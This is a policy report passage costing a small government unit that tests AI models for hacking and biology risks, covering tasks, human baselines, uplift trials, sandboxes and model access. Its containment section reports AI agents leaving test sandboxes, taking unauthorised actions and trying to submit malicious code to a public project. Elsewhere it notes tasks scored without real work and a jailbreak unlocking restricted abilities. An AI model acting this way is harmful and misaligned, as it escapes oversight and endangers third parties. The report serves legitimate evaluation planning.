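Longer tasks will probably raise the bill further. The AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold a year. To keep its tests equally challenging, a unit must lengthen its tasks at the same rate. Under the institute's power law, it would need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year, and the price per token would have to fall by 71–83% a year to keep the bill constant (own calculation). A unit with a fixed computing budget for several years may therefore have to test fewer models or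 use token budgets that are too small.

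## What do test materials, human comparisons and secure facilities cost?

A new unit can get testing software and a large stock of public tests for free. It would need about $400,000–500,000 to set up its own hacking tasks, a simulated network to attack, human completion times for comparison and a sealed environment for running the tests (own estimate, explained below). About three quarters of this is engineers' time, so it partly overlaps with the staff costs given earlier. Laboratory trials in biology cost far more, up to $1.9 million for the largest so far.

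In the estimates below, an engineer's time costs £75 ($98) an hour. This is £128,000, the middle of British level 5 pay with pension, divided by 1,700 working hours (own calculation).

### What is free

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect in April 2024. The software sends tasks to a model, gives it tools, runs multi-turn conversations and can have a second model grade the answers. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, adds dozens of ready-made tests. AISI has since released tools for isolating agents and for searching transcripts, and in June 2026 it published parts of its engineering system.

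A small unit would gain little by writing its own testing software. METR built its own, Vivaria, in 2023 and later replaced it with Inspect (METR, 2026). When METR ran five models with both programs, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. The length of task that o3 completed half the time was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. A unit that wants to compare models over several years should therefore avoid changing its software, or rerun some older models when it does.

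Singapore offers two free tools. AI Verify helps companies check their AI systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. Moonshot runs benchmarks on language models and helps testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Moonshot is more useful for a unit concerned with dangerous abilities.

Public tests become less useful once their answers are in models' training data. A unit can check for this cheaply by rewriting some of the questions with new names and numbers. If a model's score drops sharply, it probably memorized the originals. Public tests remain useful for training staff and finding faults in the unit's own system, but a high score on one is weak evidence of a dangerous ability.

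### Private tasks and their upkeep

The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that its first test collections had taken "thousands of hours" to build. The collections covered hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. If that means 2,000 to 10,000 hours at £75 an hour, the work would cost £150,000–750,000 ($195,000–975,000; own calculation).

A unit that tests only for hacking can spend less. If an engineer needs three working days to design, build and check each task, 71 tasks would take about a year and cost £128,000 ($166,000; own estimate). Three days is an assumption, and long tasks will take longer.

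Questions written by scientists can also be expensive. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, cost $0.4 million. LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Models now beat experts on most such tests, often within months of publication, so the tests are useful for ruling out a risk only during the short period when models still score low.

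Tasks also need regular repair. Between March 2025 and January 2026, METR corrected 53 of its 170 tasks and removed 15, or 40% in total (own calculation). Some descriptions were confusing, some scoring programs contained errors, and some tasks let models earn points without doing the work. METR also added 73 tasks, but METR (2026) reported in February that even the larger collection was almost too easy for the newest models. Replacing 40% of a unit's 71 hacking tasks every year would cost about £51,000 ($67,000) annually (own calculation).

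### Paying people to do the same tasks

METR sets its human baselines by paying skilled engineers to do its tasks and timing them. Its undated advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who finishes a task gets a bonus of $50 for every hour that participants take on average, and the fastest gets another $100 per hour.

Suppose three people each spend eight hours on a task and two of them finish it. METR would pay them $4,000 in total, made up of $2,400 in wages, $800 in bonuses for finishing and $800 to the fastest. That is $500 per hour of task length. At that rate, if the unit's 71 hacking tasks took three hours on average, timing people on all of them would cost about $107,000 (own calculation).

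METR's own spending seems to have been similar. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026), METR researcher David Rein recalled that measuring how long people took to complete the tasks in METR's main collection had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks was harder and more expensive.

Many of the attempts a unit pays for will be unusable. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR started with about 460 attempts and kept 286. It left out failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and those with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. To catch cheating, METR recorded participants' screens and voices and had staff review the recordings, which adds to the cost.

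Redwood Research estimates that the best models complete tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost. But the unit has to time people on each task only once, whereas it must run every new model. If each model attempt costs 3% of a person's, five attempts by each of ten models would cost one and a half times as much as one person's attempt (own calculation). Timing people is therefore better value than it first appears, provided that the tasks stay in use.

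### Why long tasks rarely have human times

In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other 26. Ten months earlier, it had measured six of 14, so the number of these long tasks had more than doubled with no increase in the number measured.

The conditions people worked under probably explain the gap, though METR's January report doesn't give a reason for it. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR mostly stopped people after eight hours. They could also drop a task that was going badly, and the chance to earn bonuses on an easier one gave them a reason to. METR then averaged only the successful attempts, which can make a task that most people fail look shorter than it is.

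Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle than finding experts who will spend several days on an artificial problem and stay until they solve it. At $500 per hour of task length, timing people on 26 eight-hour tasks would cost $104,000 (own calculation). The real sum would be higher because some tasks are longer, but METR has raised tens of millions of dollars.

The cost of timing people will matter more as tasks get longer. At the same rate, timing one person on a task that takes a month (160 working hours) would cost $80,000 (own calculation). A small unit could pay people to complete a sample of its tasks, including one or two long ones, and ask experts to estimate how long the rest would take. Its reports should say which times are estimates, because a claim that a model can do "a week of expert work" may be based on tasks that nobody has been timed on.

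### What a laboratory trial needs

A human uplift study, as described in the first section, is needed to measure how much a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. This can't be measured from how long people take to complete tasks.

The largest public human comparison is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet.

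METR, which helped run the trial, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is about $12,400 per participant (own calculation). The money had to cover much more than participants' pay:

- a fully equipped laboratory with separate areas for the two groups
- approval by an ethics board and a biosafety committee
- safety training, and safety officers to watch the work
- computers that blocked AI tools for one group and recorded what everyone did
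- scientists who judged the results without knowing which group had produced them

To keep the trial safe, Hong and colleagues used harmless bacteria and a virus that doesn't cause disease, and kept the tasks separate so that nobody built anything dangerous from start to finish.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not significant. The group with AI got further on most intermediate steps, and the researchers estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result surprised experts because OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions about their own specialities. A ministry that relied on the question-and-answer tests would have overestimated how much these models helped beginners.

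However, the trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers expected 19% of the group without AI to succeed, but only 6.6% did. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need about 350 people in each group (own calculation, using the same type of test as the original plan). At the average cost per participant, 700 people would cost $8.7 million. METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure would be lower. A larger pilot study might have shown that the planned trial was too small.

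The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released better models. METR therefore proposes two trials a year, to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do. Two trials at the same price would cost $3.8 million a year, about twice the total pay of a pre-release unit's technical staff at British rates (own calculation).

METR considers a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. For a small state both are serious obstacles, since four people are half the staff of a released-model unit. Two foundations and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the 2025 trial, so there is a precedent for sharing the cost.

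Trials on hacking can be cheaper because they need no laboratory. Suppose a unit gives people 20 hours to break into a simulated network and expects 30% to succeed without AI. With 23 people in each group, it would have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with AI. Paying participants $100 an hour would cost $92,000. To have the same chance of detecting a smaller rise, to 45%, the unit would need about 174 people in each group, at a cost of almost $700,000 (own calculation). A small unit can therefore afford only trials that look for very large effects.

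### Building a network to attack

Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack instead of a single step. The builders have to invent an organisation, with computers, user accounts, files and security flaws that an attacker must exploit one after another. They also write software that records how far each agent gets. An expert then has to complete the attack to prove that the intended route works. Every attempt needs a fresh copy of the network, because agents change the one they work on.

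Building one network would probably take an engineer six months to a year and cost £64,000–128,000 ($83,000–166,000; own estimate). Timing three people on a 20-hour network would add about $10,000. A unit with access to a national cyber security agency's training networks could adapt one of those for less.

Test networks become too easy for newer models, just as other tasks do. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and in July the institute was comparing a new network with an older one. A unit should expect to replace or extend its network every year or two.

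The tasks, the network and the sealed environment described below would take one engineer about two years (own estimate). A released-model unit with three engineers has only one for this work, so it would have to use contractors in its first year or start with a borrowed network.

### Keeping the agents contained

A hacking test gives an agent attack tools and a reason to use them, so the agent must not be able to reach anyone else's computers. Testers usually run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a sealed set of virtual machines. The model can stay on the developer's servers. Software outside the sandbox passes messages between the two, so the sandbox doesn't need an internet connection.

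Evaluators have often left the internet connection open anyway, either by mistake or because a real attacker would have one. In 2026, the testing company Irregular accidentally connected its test environment to the internet. According to OpenAI, the model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the simulation. Irregular reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has corrected the faults and added safeguards, but that its audit continues.

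In AISI's own incident, mentioned in the first section, staff had deliberately left the connection open. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts on two simulated networks in July. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those attempts. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

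The agents did this between 25 and 28 July, before the institute's general security monitoring raised an alarm. Staff then stopped all tests within an hour. A unit without its own security team might have taken much longer to notice.

Faulty test materials contributed to the incident. In some attempts, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the simulation. Checking that every task has a working solution is therefore a security measure as well as a way to get accurate scores. Agents also left the simulation in some attempts with correct instructions, so the faulty materials weren't the only cause.

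AISI responded by restricting which outside addresses its simulated networks can reach, and staff must now justify any internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks on its tasks.

Developers have also spent heavily on containment. Anthropic moved 150 engineers mainly to security work and planned new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring. A national unit doesn't need 150 engineers, but it may have to meet the developers' new rules before testing their models.

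An engineer might take three months, at a cost of £32,000 ($42,000; own estimate), to set up a sandbox with a local store of approved tools so that agents don't have to download them. Half a security engineer's post would cost £64,000 ($83,000) a year, which the staffing estimate already includes.

Live monitoring adds to the cost of tokens. In the previous section's example, about 4% of an agent's tokens are new commands and results, and the rest are repeated history. If a second model read the new text once, at Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens, the monitoring would add about $57,000 to the most expensive version of the year's tests (own calculation). A cheaper model would reduce this cost but might miss more.

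Some of AISI's other work can help a unit find weaknesses before an agent does. It offers a free benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and it has used frontier models to search its own systems for configuration errors. AISI also found that an agent inside a sandbox could work out the institute's name, identify one of the staff and reconstruct part of its research history. A unit that wants to keep its tests confidential must remove such clues from the test machines.

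The results also need protection, because a transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it, and a biology test can reveal which steps of a dangerous procedure are hardest. The Frontier Model Forum held back one biology benchmark until reviewers had considered whether publishing it could help someone cause harm. In the laboratory trial, an advisory board that included national security experts had to authorise publication.

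A small unit should store this material separately from its ordinary files, limit who can open it and log each access. The host agency or the national security service may already have suitable storage, secure rooms and cleared staff. Borrowing these would save money and, because security vetting is slow, probably time.

### The costs item by item

| Item | One-off or yearly | Price | Can states share it? |
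|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software and public tests | One-off | Free, apart from staff time | Yes, they already do |
| 71 private hacking tasks | One-off | £128,000 ($166,000), estimated | Yes, but each extra user makes a leak more likely |
| Repairing and replacing tasks | Yearly | £51,000 ($67,000), estimated | Yes |
| Human times for 71 tasks | One-off | $107,000, from METR's pay rates | Yes, if they use the same tasks and rules |
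| Human times for replacement tasks | Yearly | Up to $43,000, from METR's pay rates | Yes |
| Simulated network, with human times | Every one or two years | £72,000–136,000 ($93,000–176,000), estimated | Yes |
| Hacking trial with 46 people | Per trial | $92,000 for participants' pay, estimated | Yes |
| Biology trial with 153 people | Per trial | $1.9 million, reported by METR | Yes |
| Sandbox | One-off | £32,000 ($42,000), estimated | The design and software, but each unit must run its own |
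| Live monitoring | Yearly | About $57,000 at the highest token use, estimated | The software only |
| Half a security engineer's post | Yearly | £64,000 ($83,000), estimated | Better shared with the host agency |
| Secure storage, rooms and cleared staff | Yearly | Depends on what the host can lend | Rarely, because security rules are national |

(Estimates: own calculation. Engineers' time appears at full cost, even where the unit's staff budget already includes it.)

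## Can a government buy access to the models it wants to test?

A government can download an open-weight model for free and pay to use any model on public sale. It can test an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards, only if the developer agrees, and this access has no list price. In 2026 the US government also intervened to decide who could use some American models. Britain's institute, the best-funded of its kind, still missed at least one important model that year.

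### Five kinds of access

The table orders the types of access by how much cooperation they need from a developer, from least to most (own assessment).

| Kind of access | What the unit pays for | What it can test | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Hardware, or a company that runs the model | Abilities with and without safeguards, the effect of further training, the model's internals | The developer's decision to publish |
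| Public paid interface | Tokens at list price | The abilities that the safeguards allow, and how well the safeguards hold | Public sale in the unit's country |
| Version with safeguards reduced or off | Tokens, if the developer charges | Full ability in hacking, chemistry or biology | The developer's trust in the unit |
| Unreleased model | Staff on call, cleared people and secure rooms | The same, while the developer can still make changes | An agreement, and sometimes the consent of the developer's government |
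| Internals of a closed model | Researchers who work with the developer for weeks or months | Whether the model hides its aims or recognises that it is in a test | An unusually close agreement |

A unit can run almost any kind of test on a model with open weights, and nobody can withdraw the copy it has downloaded. But open models have recently trailed closed ones by several months on hacking tasks, so a unit with access only to open weights would learn of a dangerous ability after closed models already had it.

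The public interface shows what an ordinary customer can do with a model, but not what someone could do with a stolen copy or a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards).

Developers sometimes charge for restricted models, but the main obstacle is getting permission to use them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing scheme. These organisations paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. That is about six times the price of Opus 5.5. With the same discount for reused text, the 355 hacking attempts in the earlier example would cost up to about $60,000 (own calculation). A small unit could afford that, but Anthropic would first have to admit it to the scheme.

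Inspecting the internals of a closed model usually means going to the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A copy held by a national unit would give thieves a second target, so developers have good reason to refuse one. METR and Apollo Research each arranged for six people to work inside a developer, which would take most of the eight staff in a released-model unit.

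### The American and British agreements

On 5 May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that the centre can test them in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

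The announcement mentions no fee. Developers get free expert testing and a single point of contact in government, which may be worth more to them than payment.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed details of the agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that visitors on Monday 11 May found an error message and that the link later led to the centre's own site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the missing page had said the government would check the models for military misuse and other security flaws. The department gave no explanation. NIST's website has an announcement with the main terms, and the centre kept testing models, so the deletion is weak evidence that the agreements ended. But it shows that public notices are an unreliable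 way for outsiders to find out what a developer has promised.

In June a US executive order asked developers to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days (Information Age, *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*). The US government gets access before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models are covered, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI. A foreign institute that has to wait for access could have much less than 30 days.

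Britain's agreements with developers are voluntary too. The AI Security Institute says it has privileged access to developers' methods and helps them make decisions about safety. It has an agreement with the American centre to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. Its strongest bargaining point is probably the quality of its work, since developers credit it with finding faults that they can then fix, but a new unit would not have that record.

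### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can do so when a company's documents aren't enough to show that the company complies with the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

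This power is probably more useful after a model's release than before it. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer that offers a model only to American organisations may be out of reach (own reading). If American law forbids a company to share the model, a fine wouldn't resolve the conflict. National units can't use Article 92, although the national authorities that enforce the Act can ask the Commission to act.

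The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. It aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europeans can use strategically important AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

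### The American export order

Even a government agency in the developer's own country can lack access to a model. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American power grids and hospitals, still didn't have access to Mythos Preview weeks after its release.

Two months later, on 12 June 2026, the US government imposed a much wider restriction on foreign users by ordering Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It didn't affect the company's other models. *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute,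 explains that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it couldn't reliably check their nationality.

Amazon found a jailbreak that it said gave users of Fable, the public version, the abilities of the restricted Mythos. Anthropic called such jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

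On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days (own calculation), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI delayed the model's full public launch.

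No foreign government is publicly known to have kept access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 during those 18 days. The order didn't name Mythos Preview, and some American partners reportedly kept access to it, but it is unclear whether foreign partners did. Even the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, lost access to Mythos during the dispute, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026).

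ASPI thinks this was the first time Washington had applied export controls to the use of a frontier model rather than to chips or other hardware. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to advanced American models. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review the export-control and suspension clauses in AI contracts. A better contract might get a unit a refund, but the unit still wouldn't have the model in time for a test.

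### Britain's six weeks of uncertainty

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved American organisations only. It was the first time the British institute had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

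Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The British government had already ordered an urgent study of the consequences of losing access to the newest models.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that officials wanted to secure American systems first. One official said this had been the policy for every new frontier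 model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, while Politico says it "asked" them to. The difference may matter little in practice, because Anthropic had lost its two best models to an export order in June and had good reason to treat a request as an order.

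The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so the institute may still lack access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed the institute had lost access to anything else.

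Britain recovered its access through diplomacy. Narayan lobbied the Americans and credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Few smaller states could lobby Washington as effectively, so a unit that depends on pre-release access needs other useful work for when that access stops.

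### What smaller states have obtained

Most of the known cases come from Anthropic's decision on 2 June 2026 to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200. Until then, the British institute had been the only known body outside the United States with access, according to VietNamNet's *Thêm 150 tổ chức tại 15 quốc gia*. The table includes some larger countries for comparison.

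| Country or body | What it obtained | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mythos Preview, for the government and private companies | Cyber defence |
| Canada | Mythos Preview, through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Cyber defence |
| South Korea | Mythos Preview, for companies including Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom | Cyber defence |
| Belgium, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland | Mythos Preview, reportedly | Recipients not named |
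| France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Spain | Mythos Preview, reportedly | Recipients not named |
| NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos Preview, reportedly | Not public |
| Japan's institute | An agreement with Anthropic to exchange information and develop tests | No mention of unreleased models |
| Singapore's digital ministry | An agreement with Anthropic on technical exchanges to evaluate models | No priority access to unreleased models |

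Anthropic chose organisations that run important services or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses. This differs from letting an evaluation unit test a model and publish the results. A country's place on the list doesn't prove that its government has the model, as the South Korean companies show. Only the Australian and Canadian governments are on record as having access.

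The arrangement still helps an evaluation unit if it can work with the agency that has the model. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reported that Canada's AI minister said access would help the country's cyber defenders "test systems responsibly". A unit within such an agency, or with staff on loan from it, could learn what the model can do even if it couldn't run a full evaluation. Anthropic has also said it wants to add safety testers from around the world, according to VietNamNet. That may be the most realistic route to access for a small state, although the company hasn't published what it would require of testers.

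A government's financial ties to a developer don't guarantee it early access to models, as Singapore's case shows. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. The country ranks second of 121 in use of Anthropic's models relative to its population, and more than 1,500 of its government technology staff write software with them. It also has years of experience in testing models. Yet when Anthropic signed its agreement with Singapore on 14 October, the company's regional policy head, Michael Sellitto, said that the country gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). He added that any organisation can apply to the company's cyber verification programme. GIC invests for profit and may never have asked for access, so the case doesn't rule out that an investor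 could get it by making it a condition of investing.

None of the smaller states in the table is known to test frontier models before release. Their arrangements cover defensive use or sharing information. So far, only the British and American governments regularly test models before release.

### Developers' credits

Some developers give evaluators credits to use their models. Britain plans to spend £100 million ($130 million) on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it credits worth up to £200 million ($260 million), according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits are worth over 700 times the cost of the most expensive version of the year's hacking tests described earlier (own calculation), so the lab will probably use most of them for research.

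Credits are payment in kind, and a government shouldn't count them as cash. They can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment, and the lab can spend them only on the donors' models. They probably also cost the donors less than their face value, because list prices normally include a profit.

A unit that relies on credits from developers may start to favour those developers' models, because it could test them for free but would have to pay to test a rival's model or to rent servers for a Chinese open-weight one. It would also have to consider whether a damaging report might affect the next round of credits, even if the developer never mentioned it.

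Credits don't guarantee access either. During the June export order, a foreign unit with unused Anthropic credits couldn't have spent them on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Credits for biology tests are much more useful if they come with a model version that has fewer safeguards. The British government had published few details about the lab when it announced the funding, and it is unclear whether the donors will provide such versions.

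A small unit could use credits for trial runs and tuning, which make up half the cost of the earlier testing programme, and pay for the final tests itself. If it lost the credits, it would have less preparation but could still produce results. The maximum programme of ten models would require $177,500 a year from the unit's own budget (own calculation). The unit should also get the developer's written agreement that the credits give the company no say over what the unit tests or publishes.

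## What would a minimal credible unit cost?

An eight-person unit that tests released models for hacking ability would cost about $0.9–1.5 million a year in a low-wage country and $2.7–3.3 million in a high-wage one (own estimate, explained below). A smaller unit could check other people's tests, but it would have no results of its own to compare with a developer's.

### What makes a finding credible

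Suppose a government unit reports that a new model can't break into a hospital network. To decide whether to believe the claim, an outsider would ask who paid for the test, how hard the testers tried, whether they explained what they did, and whether they could contradict the developer.

At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence said that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Private evaluators only partly solve this problem, because they may come to depend on the same companies for income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* therefore proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments.

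Taxpayers fund a government unit, so it can stay independent of developers at little cost. It has to pay for its final tests itself, stop staff from holding developers' shares and declare any remaining ties. It also needs protection from its own government, which may want the same developers to invest in the country. Funding doesn't provide that protection. In the American centre's case, for example, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

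Testing a model thoroughly enough costs much more. If a model fails a task five times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% (own calculation: the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). More attempts improve the estimate for that task, but a precise overall score also needs many different tasks. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

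With 71 private hacking tasks and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take 384 tasks, and writing the extra 313 would cost about $730,000 at the price per task used earlier (own calculation). A minimal unit has to accept the wider margin and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences. It should also tune its prompts on public tasks, to keep all 71 private ones for the final test.

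The token budget matters too. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and that difference could put the model over a danger threshold.

Publishing the methods mostly takes staff time. ISED wants evaluators to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The unit can keep dangerous material private and still explain how it made and checked its tasks, perhaps with a few invented examples. It can give developers and trusted governments more detail than the public. Outsiders then have to trust the parts of the test they can't see, so it would help if another country's institute inspected the private tasks.

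Finally, a developer that dislikes a result will probably say the unit ran the model badly, and may be right. NAAIMES warns that a company hosting a model may compress it or shorten the text it can process, which can lower its scores. The unit should therefore reproduce some of the developer's published scores before disputing others. It also needs complete logs, including the model version, host, settings and exact version of the test code. Someone at the unit must understand all this well enough to defend the result to the developer's engineers.

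Independence and openness add little to a unit's cost. The minimum budget depends mainly on thorough tests and competent staff, because even one narrow evaluation takes experienced engineers, private tasks and many tokens. How small that budget can be is still a matter of judgement. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and which steps a poorly funded evaluator should prioritise.

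A unit at the review level can be independent and open about its methods. It can show that a developer's evidence doesn't support a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. For questions about what a model can do, the minimal credible unit is therefore one at the released-model level (own assessment).

### The Institute for Progress estimate

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published the fullest cost estimate so far, for the American centre. It estimates that a "limited" centre, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" centre would cost $84 million and could do every task assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with staff numbers at similar bodies.

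The model starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the American government's general pay scale in Washington. Multiplying this by 1.8 gives an all-in cost of about $350,000 per post. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power:

cost = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

Each post therefore costs $454,300. At that rate, $26 million pays for about 57 staff and $84 million for about 185 (own calculation).

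IFP also divides the work of the equipped centre into four parts:

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** |

If these sums cover only staff at $350,000 each, they pay for about 149 people. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical posts, which would bring the total to 163–173 people and the budget to $74–79 million (own calculation). That is $5–10 million less than the $84 million, so the published inputs only roughly match it.

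The estimate is much less useful for a smaller state. It is based on American salaries, and about a quarter of the $52 million pays for work other than building and running tests, such as hackathons and industry meetings. Some of the testing also serves American priorities, such as looking for Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors in foreign models. The "limited" centre is also larger than the minimum, since it would have almost twice as many staff as the real centre, which has tested unreleased models with about 30.

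Budgeting for computing power as a share of payroll also causes problems outside the United States. The formula gives $30,800 per post at American wages. In a country where a post costs $100,000, it would give only $8,800 per post, or about $70,000 for a unit of eight (own calculation). But tokens cost the same in both countries, and the most expensive version of the hacking tests described earlier would cost $355,000.

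IFP may also count some overheads twice. It takes the multiplier of 1.8 from the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at NIST, the centre's parent body. Those operating costs should already include premises, equipment and administration, so the additional 10% may be unnecessary. Without it, the two budgets would fall to $23.6 million and $76.4 million (own calculation).

Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. IFP expects a finished test to last "many years" before it needs major changes, which would free engineers for other work, but METR had to correct or remove 40% of its tasks within ten months. IFP acknowledges that a single rate for every post overstates administrators' pay and understates senior researchers' pay.

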